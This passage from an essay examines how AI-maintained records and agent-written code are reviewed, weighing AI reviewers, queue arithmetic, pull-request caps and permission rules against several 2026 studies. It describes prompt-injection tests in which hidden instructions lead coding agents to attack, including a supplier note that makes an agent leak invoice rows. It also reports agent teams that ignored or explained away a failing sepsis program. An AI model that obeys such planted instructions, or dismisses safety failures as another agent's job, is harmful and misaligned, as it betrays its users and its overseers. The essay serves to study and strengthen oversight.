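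The software should keep claims that the team has abandoned and mark them as abandoned. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes an AI-maintained wiki that contained two claims that 20 out of 20 questions had been answered. An audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one case and 12 in the other, and further work raised both figures to 18. The wiki kept the original claims, the audit and the corrected results side by side, so a later reader or agent could see why the first figures were wrong.

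Claims also go out of date. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) presents a memory system in which confidence in unused beliefs decays towards uncertainty. This makes sense for a competitor's delivery times, which change often, but not for the width of a desk. Setting a review date for each claim would handle both.

Even when each entry is good, the whole text needs periodic review, because a single diff doesn't show drift or contradictions between pages. The reviewer should compare the document with the version from the last full review, check important claims against their original sources, and group repeated evidence before recalculating confidence. An agent can do some of the searching. The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) looks for unsupported facts and contradictions each time it has processed a set number of articles, and repairs the pages itself. In a belief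 document, it would be safer for the agent to propose each repair separately, with its source, than to rewrite the text.

A team without time to check every claim could start with the claims that many other pages rely on, because an error in one of them would affect the most pages. Such an error could also be the hardest to correct. *Memory as Metabolism* warns that a wiki's dominant interpretation tends to become better protected over time, while people and agents dismiss new evidence against it more easily.

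## Can another AI do the reviewing?

If a second AI accepts or rejects each proposal, the first agent still can't change the live record on its own, and no person has to read every diff. How much this protects the record depends on how many of the first agent's errors the second AI detects.

### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. When agents write the code, the queue grows, and reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus concludes that mandatory human review of AI-written code slows a team down and gives it only the appearance of assurance.

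An AI reviewer works at any hour and applies the same scrutiny to the last change of the day as to the first. It can read the full test suite and the history of every function a change touches, then repair a fault and rerun the tests. Monperrus would let an agent approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

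The criticism of human review is consistent with the experiment with 1,053 Claude Code testers, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. The evidence for replacing human reviewers with AI is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies heavily on benchmarks in which agents write repairs rather than judge someone else's. Monperrus also expects agents to spread knowledge by explaining each change in writing, but that works only if colleagues read the explanations.

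GitHub already supports part of this arrangement. In September, it introduced a setting that lets Copilot approve pull requests and counts its approval towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so a team could allow it for documentation but not for payment code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

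GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot can automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. A team could therefore have Copilot both write and review a change. Segregation of duties works in a ledger partly because the clerk and the approver are different people with different interests and knowledge. Two copies of the same model may have the same interests and knowledge.

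### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions also supports AI review. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

Anthropic selected sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

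These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include six seriously harmful ones, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions in total and 250 automatic ones, the harmful share is 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in automatic mode, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic has not shown that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the percentages alone.

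The grader could also overstate the classifier's accuracy. Both are AI models, and if they overlook the same kinds of harm, the grader will miss the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. People could test for this by grading a sample of the sessions themselves.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives clearer evidence that a second AI can help. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. With full access and no reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03 per cent of attempts. With the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex turned on, the figure fell to 5.83 per cent. The newest Claude models carried out the attack in an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts without a reviewer and in none with one, so their reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

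### How many bugs AI reviewers find

A test on complete pull requests is more relevant to proposed changes to a shared record. The October 2026 benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had spotted before merging, and the other half contained a bug that people found later. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug, and they got credit if one of their first five comments described it.

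The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had spotted before merging and 64.2 per cent of the bugs they had not, an average of 71.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7 per cent. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Newer models have come out since, and they would probably do better, given the trend.

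The benchmark was designed so that people had "caught" 50 per cent of the bugs. Adding the bugs that only Opus 5 found brings the total to 82.1 per cent. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed, so the 50 per cent is not a human catch rate. The total also relies on the assumption that people would keep finding the same bugs once an AI was reviewing too. The paper cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to report more minor problems but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time.

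The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when the reviewer needed other files, knowledge of the project or a test run to find it. The odds were about half as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because the reviewer concentrated on whether the fix worked.

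Results were also up to 25.5 per cent lower on 800 changes from two private codebases at a large company. Only 22.8 per cent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may come from company knowledge that was not in the models' training data.

The reviewers usually missed bugs in files they had opened. The leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what a code comment and the pull request description said it should, yet every model accepted it. The models could have run the code to check, but they did so in only about 8 per cent of their steps.

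This looks much like automation bias in people, and it supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's messages from its classifier. The benchmark did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how many good changes these reviewers would have delayed.

### More effort or a different model?

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of mistake on a harder set of changes. They collected 90 repairs that agents wrote for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed every repair at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The table gives the share of wrong repairs each model caught and the average cost of a review.

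| Effort | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% ($0.044) | 35% ($0.023) | 22% ($0.002) |
| Medium | 53% ($0.095) | 40% ($0.027) | 36% ($0.004) |
| High | 55% ($0.120) | 51% ($0.047) | 49% ($0.008) |

The reviewers rejected between 6 and 20 per cent of the 35 correct repairs, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still approve repairs without properly checking them. At low effort, Opus gave a verdict with no recorded reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews. It accepted all 18 repairs, and 6 of them were wrong.

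The low catch rates partly reflect a strict standard. The stricter tests came from the project's official repairs, and Shen and colleagues used a model to assess whether the original bug reports required the behavior being tested. The model classified that behavior as not required for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs and clearly required for only six. Opus at medium or high effort caught five of those six. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong repair, the reviewer described the defect but accepted the repair anyway, which may have been reasonable in some cases.

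Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that has an AI review every change before it goes through. They still conclude that no setting was a strong safeguard.

A team with money for more review could raise the effort or add a second model. Raising Opus from medium to high effort caught one more wrong repair and cost an extra $0.026 per review. Based on the study's counts, keeping Opus at medium and also requiring approval from Haiku at high effort would have caught five more, for an extra $0.008. The second check would also block some good changes, because Haiku wrongly rejected four correct repairs.

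### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Adding Haiku helped much less than it would have if the two models had made unrelated mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of bad proposals, together they miss only 4 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but still miss 20 per cent when they both overlook the same proposals.

For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*, the share of bad proposals that both miss is

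*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical.

| Correlation (*r*) | Missed by both, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong repairs, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same repairs, or 24 per cent. They both missed 21, or 38 per cent, a correlation of about 0.57. With the same correlation, two reviewers who each missed 20 per cent of bad proposals would both miss about 13 per cent.

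Monperrus suggests running several agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes in. The October benchmark tested a version of this. Of the bugs that people had found only after merging, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0 per cent working alone. A coordinating agent that combined three of Sol's reviews caught 53.6 per cent, and one that combined reviews by Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52.8 per cent. Using models from two companies was therefore no better than running Sol three times.

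If the three models had missed bugs independently, together they would have caught about 86 per cent. Not all of the shortfall comes from the models missing the same bugs, because the coordinating agent may have dropped correct comments, and only the first five comments counted. The panel cost more than three times as much as Sol alone, and a single review by Opus 5 caught more bugs than the panel did, at 64.2 per cent.

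Even dissimilar reviewers can miss the same errors, because some bugs are hard for anyone to see and a misleading description can fool every model that reads it. In the study by Shen and colleagues, whether a reviewer caught an error depended far more on the repair under review than on the reviewer's model or effort level.

### Errors that depend on outside knowledge

AI reviewers may struggle most to catch errors that look correct to anyone who doesn't know a particular rule. Zietsman (2026) tested this by planting bugs in short functions and asking models to review each function five times. Claude found all the textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in all five reviews.

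The next five functions each broke a convention from outside programming. Claude found three of these bugs every time and another in four of its five attempts. It never found the last one, in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method the bond market doesn't use. The code was tidy and the arithmetic was correct, so nothing looked wrong.

Zietsman then gave five more such functions to four reviewers based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini caught the swap, and it did so every time. All five of Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the real rule. In this case, a reviewer from another company would have prevented the error. But all four reviewers missed a breach of the medical coding rule that certain codes for the external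 cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

Tests that Zietsman wrote from the conventions caught every bug, but Zietsman already knew where the bugs were. The experiments were also very small and used models from early 2026. Newer models probably know more published rules, but they still can't know a company's unwritten or confidential rules unless somebody supplies them.

The second experiment suggests a remedy. At first, the comments in the functions happened to state the conventions, and Zietsman removed the comments because the reviewer could simply compare the code with them. In a working system, a reviewer should make exactly that comparison, provided the rule comes from a trustworthy source. The Selenium case shows the danger of taking the rule from the author of the change.

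A second AI reviewing the standing desk's new price needs the supplier's price list, just as a person does, and it should find the list itself. If it opens the file that the first agent attached, and that file is for the wrong country, it may approve the wrong price.

### Why merge rates say little about quality

In records from real projects, AI review seems to do badly. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written pull requests on GitHub by who reviewed them. Developers merged 45.20 per cent of the 281 reviewed only by AI and 68.37 per cent of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

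A merge rate, like an approval rate, can be higher for a worse reviewer. If 40 of 100 changes are bad, a perfect reviewer lets 60 through, while one that catches no bad changes lets all 100 through.

The AI reviewers in this study only left comments, and none approved or rejected a change. A pull request with only AI comments may be one that no maintainer cared about, which would lower its chances of being merged whatever the AI wrote. In line with this, 20 per cent of those requests were still open, compared with 10 per cent of those that people had reviewed.

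Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the abandoned changes partly to unhelpful comments. In 60.2 per cent of the 98 changes that developers closed without merging, at most 30 per cent of the AI's comments raised an important problem. But the researchers identified important comments largely by keywords. They also did not score the comments on merged changes, and those comments may have been just as unhelpful.

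### Judgement where nothing can be tested

Researchers can build a benchmark from past bugs, but not from most past edits to a belief document. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

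With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Models that lead other benchmarks, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. Models have rapidly improved at finding bugs, but so far they haven't clearly improved at this task.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was more useful. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

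People also needed help to agree. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before the discussions. It rose to 68 per cent afterwards, counting only the choices they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were misreadings, which a second reader can correct quickly.

An AI reviewer of a belief document could therefore usefully check whether a survey really had 40 respondents, or whether an article repeats evidence already counted. There is little sign yet that it can judge whether the team should find the argument convincing.

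### Reviewers in a team of agents

Even a capable AI reviewer may leave a problem for somebody else to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

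A manager agent split the work among eight other agents, one part each. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than with a program built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. The pattern differed on a second task, so a stronger model does not always make a worse team.

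The researchers then added reviewers. In some teams each agent had its own reviewer, in others the agents reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they saw it fail patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job.

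In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one agent became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. All the agents in a team used the same model, so the study doesn't show whether mixed teams would behave differently.

If one AI reviews a knowledge base's prices, another its delivery terms and a third its refund policy, each might approve sound edits to its own pages while the pages come to contradict one another. One agent could be responsible for keeping the whole record consistent. It would not need direct write access, because it could propose edits to any page and reject proposals that conflict with another page.

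## How can a review queue be kept workable?

Agents can draft changes faster than people can check them, so a team that adopts propose-only agents may soon have more proposals than it can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes how one mid-sized software company coped. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave developers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

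Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and the heaviest users gained the most. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

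### How the company kept up

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
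| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now had 310. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many as before without comment. These approvals don't by themselves prove that reviewers were approving changes without checking them.

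Detailed review also slowed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share were merged without detailed review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

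Each developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold while their pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new codebases, so other companies may gain less.

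### Who bears the cost

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports further results from the survey of 239 practitioners about trust in AI-written code. Since such code became common, 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are respondents' impressions, not measurements of their workload. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers call this burden reviewability debt, the work a reviewer inherits when a proposal looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear.

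Open-source maintainers have even less control over their workload, because anyone can send them a pull request. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, a project that builds software for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to treat the effort of writing a pull request as a sign of commitment that deserved a careful review, but a pull request can now come from a short instruction to an agent, which doesn't show much commitment.

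In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb writes that replies to review comments often arrive within minutes and look like unedited AI output. These exchanges teach neither side much, and Lamb could give the same comments to an agent directly. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software.

### The arithmetic of a queue

In the simplest queueing model, proposals arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and some take longer than others. The average time from submission to decision, in days, is

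1 / (proposals the reviewer can handle per day − proposals that arrive per day).

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and can handle 40 proposals, at 12 minutes each.

| Proposals arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 3 |
| 36 | 0.25 day (2 hours) | 9 |
| 38 | 0.5 day (4 hours) | 19 |
| 39 | 1 day | 39 |
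| 44 | No stable average: the backlog grows by 4 a day | Keeps growing |

Increasing the load by about a quarter, from 30 to 38 proposals a day, makes the average time to a decision five times as long. Reviewers can't use a quiet hour to review proposals that haven't arrived yet, and those who are almost fully booked have few quiet hours in which to catch up. An organisation that wants quick decisions therefore has to leave its reviewers some spare time.

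Agents can make the wait longer by submitting proposals in batches. If an agent submits 30 proposals at once, and each takes exactly 12 minutes to review, the average time to a decision is about three hours instead of 48 minutes. Spreading the same proposals over the day would shorten the wait without reducing the work.

At 44 a day, the backlog reaches 80 after 20 working days. A similar imbalance may explain the 13-day waits on Russian Wikipedia.

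A reviewer can also keep up by spending less time on each proposal. At 160 proposals a day, each gets 3 minutes instead of 12. The queue stays short, so a manager who watches only waiting times will see no problem. But in 3 minutes the reviewer may only have time to read the new desk price, not to open the supplier's price list. The manager would also need to track time per review and use seeded tests to see whether the catch rate has fallen.

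### Limiting the number of open proposals

Since June, GitHub has let project owners cap how many pull requests each outside contributor can have open at once. A contributor who reaches the cap must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Owners can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count toward the cap. DataFusion adopted a limit after contributors submitted ten or more pull requests in a day.

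GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that maintainers have welcomed the limits, but their approval doesn't show how much the limits shorten queues or improve submissions. A cap per account also does little when many newcomers each send one pull request. At DataFusion, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

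A company can cap the total number of open proposals because it controls all its agents. If its agents may have at most 20 proposals open and the reviewer handles 40 a day, a new proposal should wait about half a day at most. Any further corrections have to wait until there is room in the queue, and the record stays wrong until the agents can submit them. But if a supplier changes a price three times during that wait, the agent only needs to propose the latest price. Agents should submit urgent corrections first.

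MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the open-source projects tldraw and Flue have gone further and no longer accept outside pull requests, partly because AI usually writes them. Their maintainers use their own agents instead, which lets them choose when new work arrives, though they still have to decide how much to check.

Such restrictions can shut out useful contributors. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects with more than two million pull requests and issues. In 2025, the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers merged was 18.18 per cent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. This may be because maintainers became stricter or because submissions got worse. A company that caps its own agents should also check whether the cap keeps out good corrections.

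### Making each proposal small

In the survey, 51.0 per cent of reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if it was very large and not clearly divided. Reviews in Chromium OS and tests of AI reviewers both suggest that reviewers also miss more faults in larger changes. Yet at the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

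A cap on the number of open proposals can make review harder, because an agent can stay under the cap by putting several changes into one proposal. A team that sets a cap should also limit each proposal to one purpose.

Splitting changes too finely also slows review. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to open a supplier's price list and confirm that it is for the right country, then half a minute to check each price. Forty price changes take 24 minutes in one proposal and three hours in forty separate ones, if the reviewer opens the list each time. It makes sense to group changes that rely on the same source, but the reviewer should still be able to reject one price without rejecting the other 39.

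### Attaching evidence

Rahman and colleagues asked the same 239 practitioners which two things would most help them review a pull request efficiently. The table shows the share who chose each of the most common answers.

| What the author could supply | For a person's pull request | For an AI-written one |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A way to reproduce the problem, or a test written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
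| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A statement of ownership | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Smaller, staged pull requests | 40.2% | 33.5% |

Practitioners were also less willing to accept tests as proof when the code came from an AI. For a person's code, 41.0 per cent said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often convinced them to approve, compared with 23.8 per cent for AI-written code. When reviewing AI-written code, 55.2 per cent relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases, but more practitioners said they would run or inspect the tests than for a person's code. They wanted evidence they could examine, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

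A proposal to change the price of a desk could include the relevant line of the price list, with the list's date and country. The software should retrieve that line from an approved source, so that the agent can't misquote it or attach a file for the wrong country. A general assurance that the agent has verified the price would only give the reviewer more to read.

The survey shows what reviewers would like but not what helps them catch errors. Rahman and colleagues suggest an experiment comparing the speed and accuracy of reviews with and without evidence that the reviewer can check.

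### Showing what a change will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

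The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four screens, 20 people to each, and had every volunteer judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
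| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence statement said that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Reviewers had to compare this with the user's instructions themselves. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers did equally badly with the log and the consequence screen, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

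Reviewers took twice as long per decision with the consequence screen as with the short description, so they could handle only half as many requests in the same time. An organisation might reserve the screen for changes that can do serious damage. For a proposed change to a delivery charge, for example, it could show how many products and unsent quotes the change would affect. This information has to be accurate, but Hossain and colleagues did not test what reviewers do when it is wrong.

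Hossain and colleagues also let software block actions automatically, using its own record of where each file's contents came from. With one of the two agents they tested, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest sending a person only the cases the software cannot settle. This would shorten the queue but leave the reviewer with the hardest decisions.

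### Approving a plan first

A reviewer can also approve a plan before the agent drafts any changes. For example, a plan to replace every price in the German catalogue with the price from a named file might cover 300 edits. If the file is wrong, the reviewer can stop all 300 at once. Lamb often sees AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem or a problem that doesn't exist. A reviewer could reject such work at the planning stage in a few minutes.

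When practitioners suspect that a newcomer has sent an AI-written pull request without much thought, 38.1 per cent would require the newcomer to discuss the issue before submitting code. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts.

An agent can still make mistakes when it carries out an approved plan. In the German catalogue, it might copy a price into the wrong row. Software can compare each new price with the file and reject any edit outside the price column, so the reviewer only has to look at the exceptions. Software can't check a rewritten refund policy this way, so someone still has to read it.

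### Accepting low-risk changes automatically

Reviewers can save the most time by not reviewing some proposals at all. In the survey, 73.6 per cent of practitioners said they would be likely to accept simple AI-written clean-up without further explanation if the automated tests passed. The figure was 66.9 per cent for documentation, 19.7 per cent for reorganised code that was supposed to behave exactly as before, and 5.4 per cent for security-sensitive code.

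These categories don't transfer directly to other records. Programmers may regard a mistake in documentation as minor, but staff and customers rely on the documentation in a company knowledge base, so a wrong sentence about refunds could do more harm than a badly named variable.

The sorting should also not depend only on a model's judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a model that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting something. In simulated bans on each kind of action, the model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools that the ban should have stopped. The model also labelled some ambiguous tools differently between attempts. A fixed rule, such as "any change to a bank account needs review", avoids this problem as long as the software can identify the field.

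Suppose 160 proposals arrive each day and fixed rules accept 130 of them automatically. The reviewer examines the other 30, plus a random 5 of the 130. That makes 35 reviews a day, which allows 12 minutes for each, and the average time to a decision is 0.2 day. If the error rate among automatically accepted changes suddenly jumped to 20 per cent, the day's sample of 5 would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one bad change.

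The sample is less useful for detecting a low error rate. If the reviewer checks 100 changes over 20 working days and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about four wrong changes a day. Automatic acceptance is a form of direct write with later review, but most changes are never reviewed.

Removing the easy decisions may not help people make the difficult ones either. In the experiment on permission policies, one group judged all 18 actions, while another judged only ten because a model had automatically allowed eight harmless ones. The group with ten blocked 53.9 per cent of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6 per cent for the group with 18. The session lasted only minutes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone faces a long queue every day.

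### Naming a responsible reviewer

When a whole department shares a review queue, each person may expect somebody else to check a proposal. Naming one reviewer for each proposal makes it clear who should check it. In the survey, 26 of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules were about sending risky changes to the right person, such as having a security specialist review changes to login code.

Naming a maintenance owner in a pull request may not be enough. When practitioners chose the two most useful things for a pull request to include, only about 13 per cent picked a named owner, whoever wrote the code. For AI-written code, 33.9 per cent picked a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change". A person who makes that statement accepts responsibility, whereas software can fill in a name. In the sepsis experiment, the remedy that worked for the AI teams also made one agent responsible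 for the whole result.

Proposals wait longer when each is assigned to one reviewer on arrival than when reviewers share a queue. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 40 proposals a day and 76 arrive daily. If each has a separate queue of 38, a proposal waits half a day on average for a decision. If both take proposals from a single queue, the average is about a quarter of a day, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. A team could keep a shared queue for routine proposals and assign each one to whoever picks it up. For proposals that need a particular specialist, it should also name a deputy who can take over during holidays.

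### Can rules written in advance replace review?

The experiment on permission policies also tested whether people could make decisions before an agent started work. In August 2026, 35 participants each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They then supervised the same imagined day as the group that judged every action.

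| | Every action judged individually | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the user's goals that participants or their rules blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned such an action | 40.3% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing the rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The researcher had added participants to this group after random assignment ended. Among the participants assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

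The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions open. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The rules did not reliably save time, and participants who set them felt about as much in control as those who judged every action.

It is unclear why the rules group approved more. Their "never" rules had already blocked some actions that participants would have refused, which would raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the group also blocked fewer actions in total. Participants may have assumed that their rules had already blocked the dangerous actions, although the experiment did not test this.

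The result is evidence against replacing review with broad rules that mostly require the agent to ask, but it is weaker evidence against rules that decide without asking. Every action involving private data in the imagined day went beyond the user's goals, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. Across all four categories, though, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required, along with 31 excessive ones.

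The paper suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. In a company's records, a rule might accept price changes of up to 5 per cent from one supplier's current price list and send the rest to a reviewer. The software could propose such a rule after a reviewer had approved many similar changes. Someone should first check a sample of those changes against the price list, because the reviewer may have approved them without looking, and the rule would make that lack of checking permanent.

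## When should an agent be allowed only to propose?

Reviewing an agent's edits before they go live is worthwhile when it prevents enough harm to justify the effort. This depends on the kind of edit, so it might make sense to give the same agent direct write access for spelling corrections but propose-only permission for payments.

### The rule

For one kind of edit, such as correcting prices, let *p* be the share of the agent's edits that are bad and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches. *L* is the average loss when a bad edit goes live, allowing for the chance that someone later finds and reverts it. *r* is the cost of reviewing an edit, and *w* is the cost of delaying it.

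If the agent writes directly, bad edits cost the organisation an average of *p* × *L* per edit. With prior review, only the bad edits that the reviewer misses go live, so the average falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Review therefore saves *p* × *c* × *L* and pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *w*.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It uses the share of entries still wrong after review, including any errors the reviewer introduces. If a reviewer leaves 1 per cent of entries wrong whatever the software does, review can't improve on software that gets fewer than 1 per cent wrong, even if the review is free.

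### Three cases with invented figures

The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

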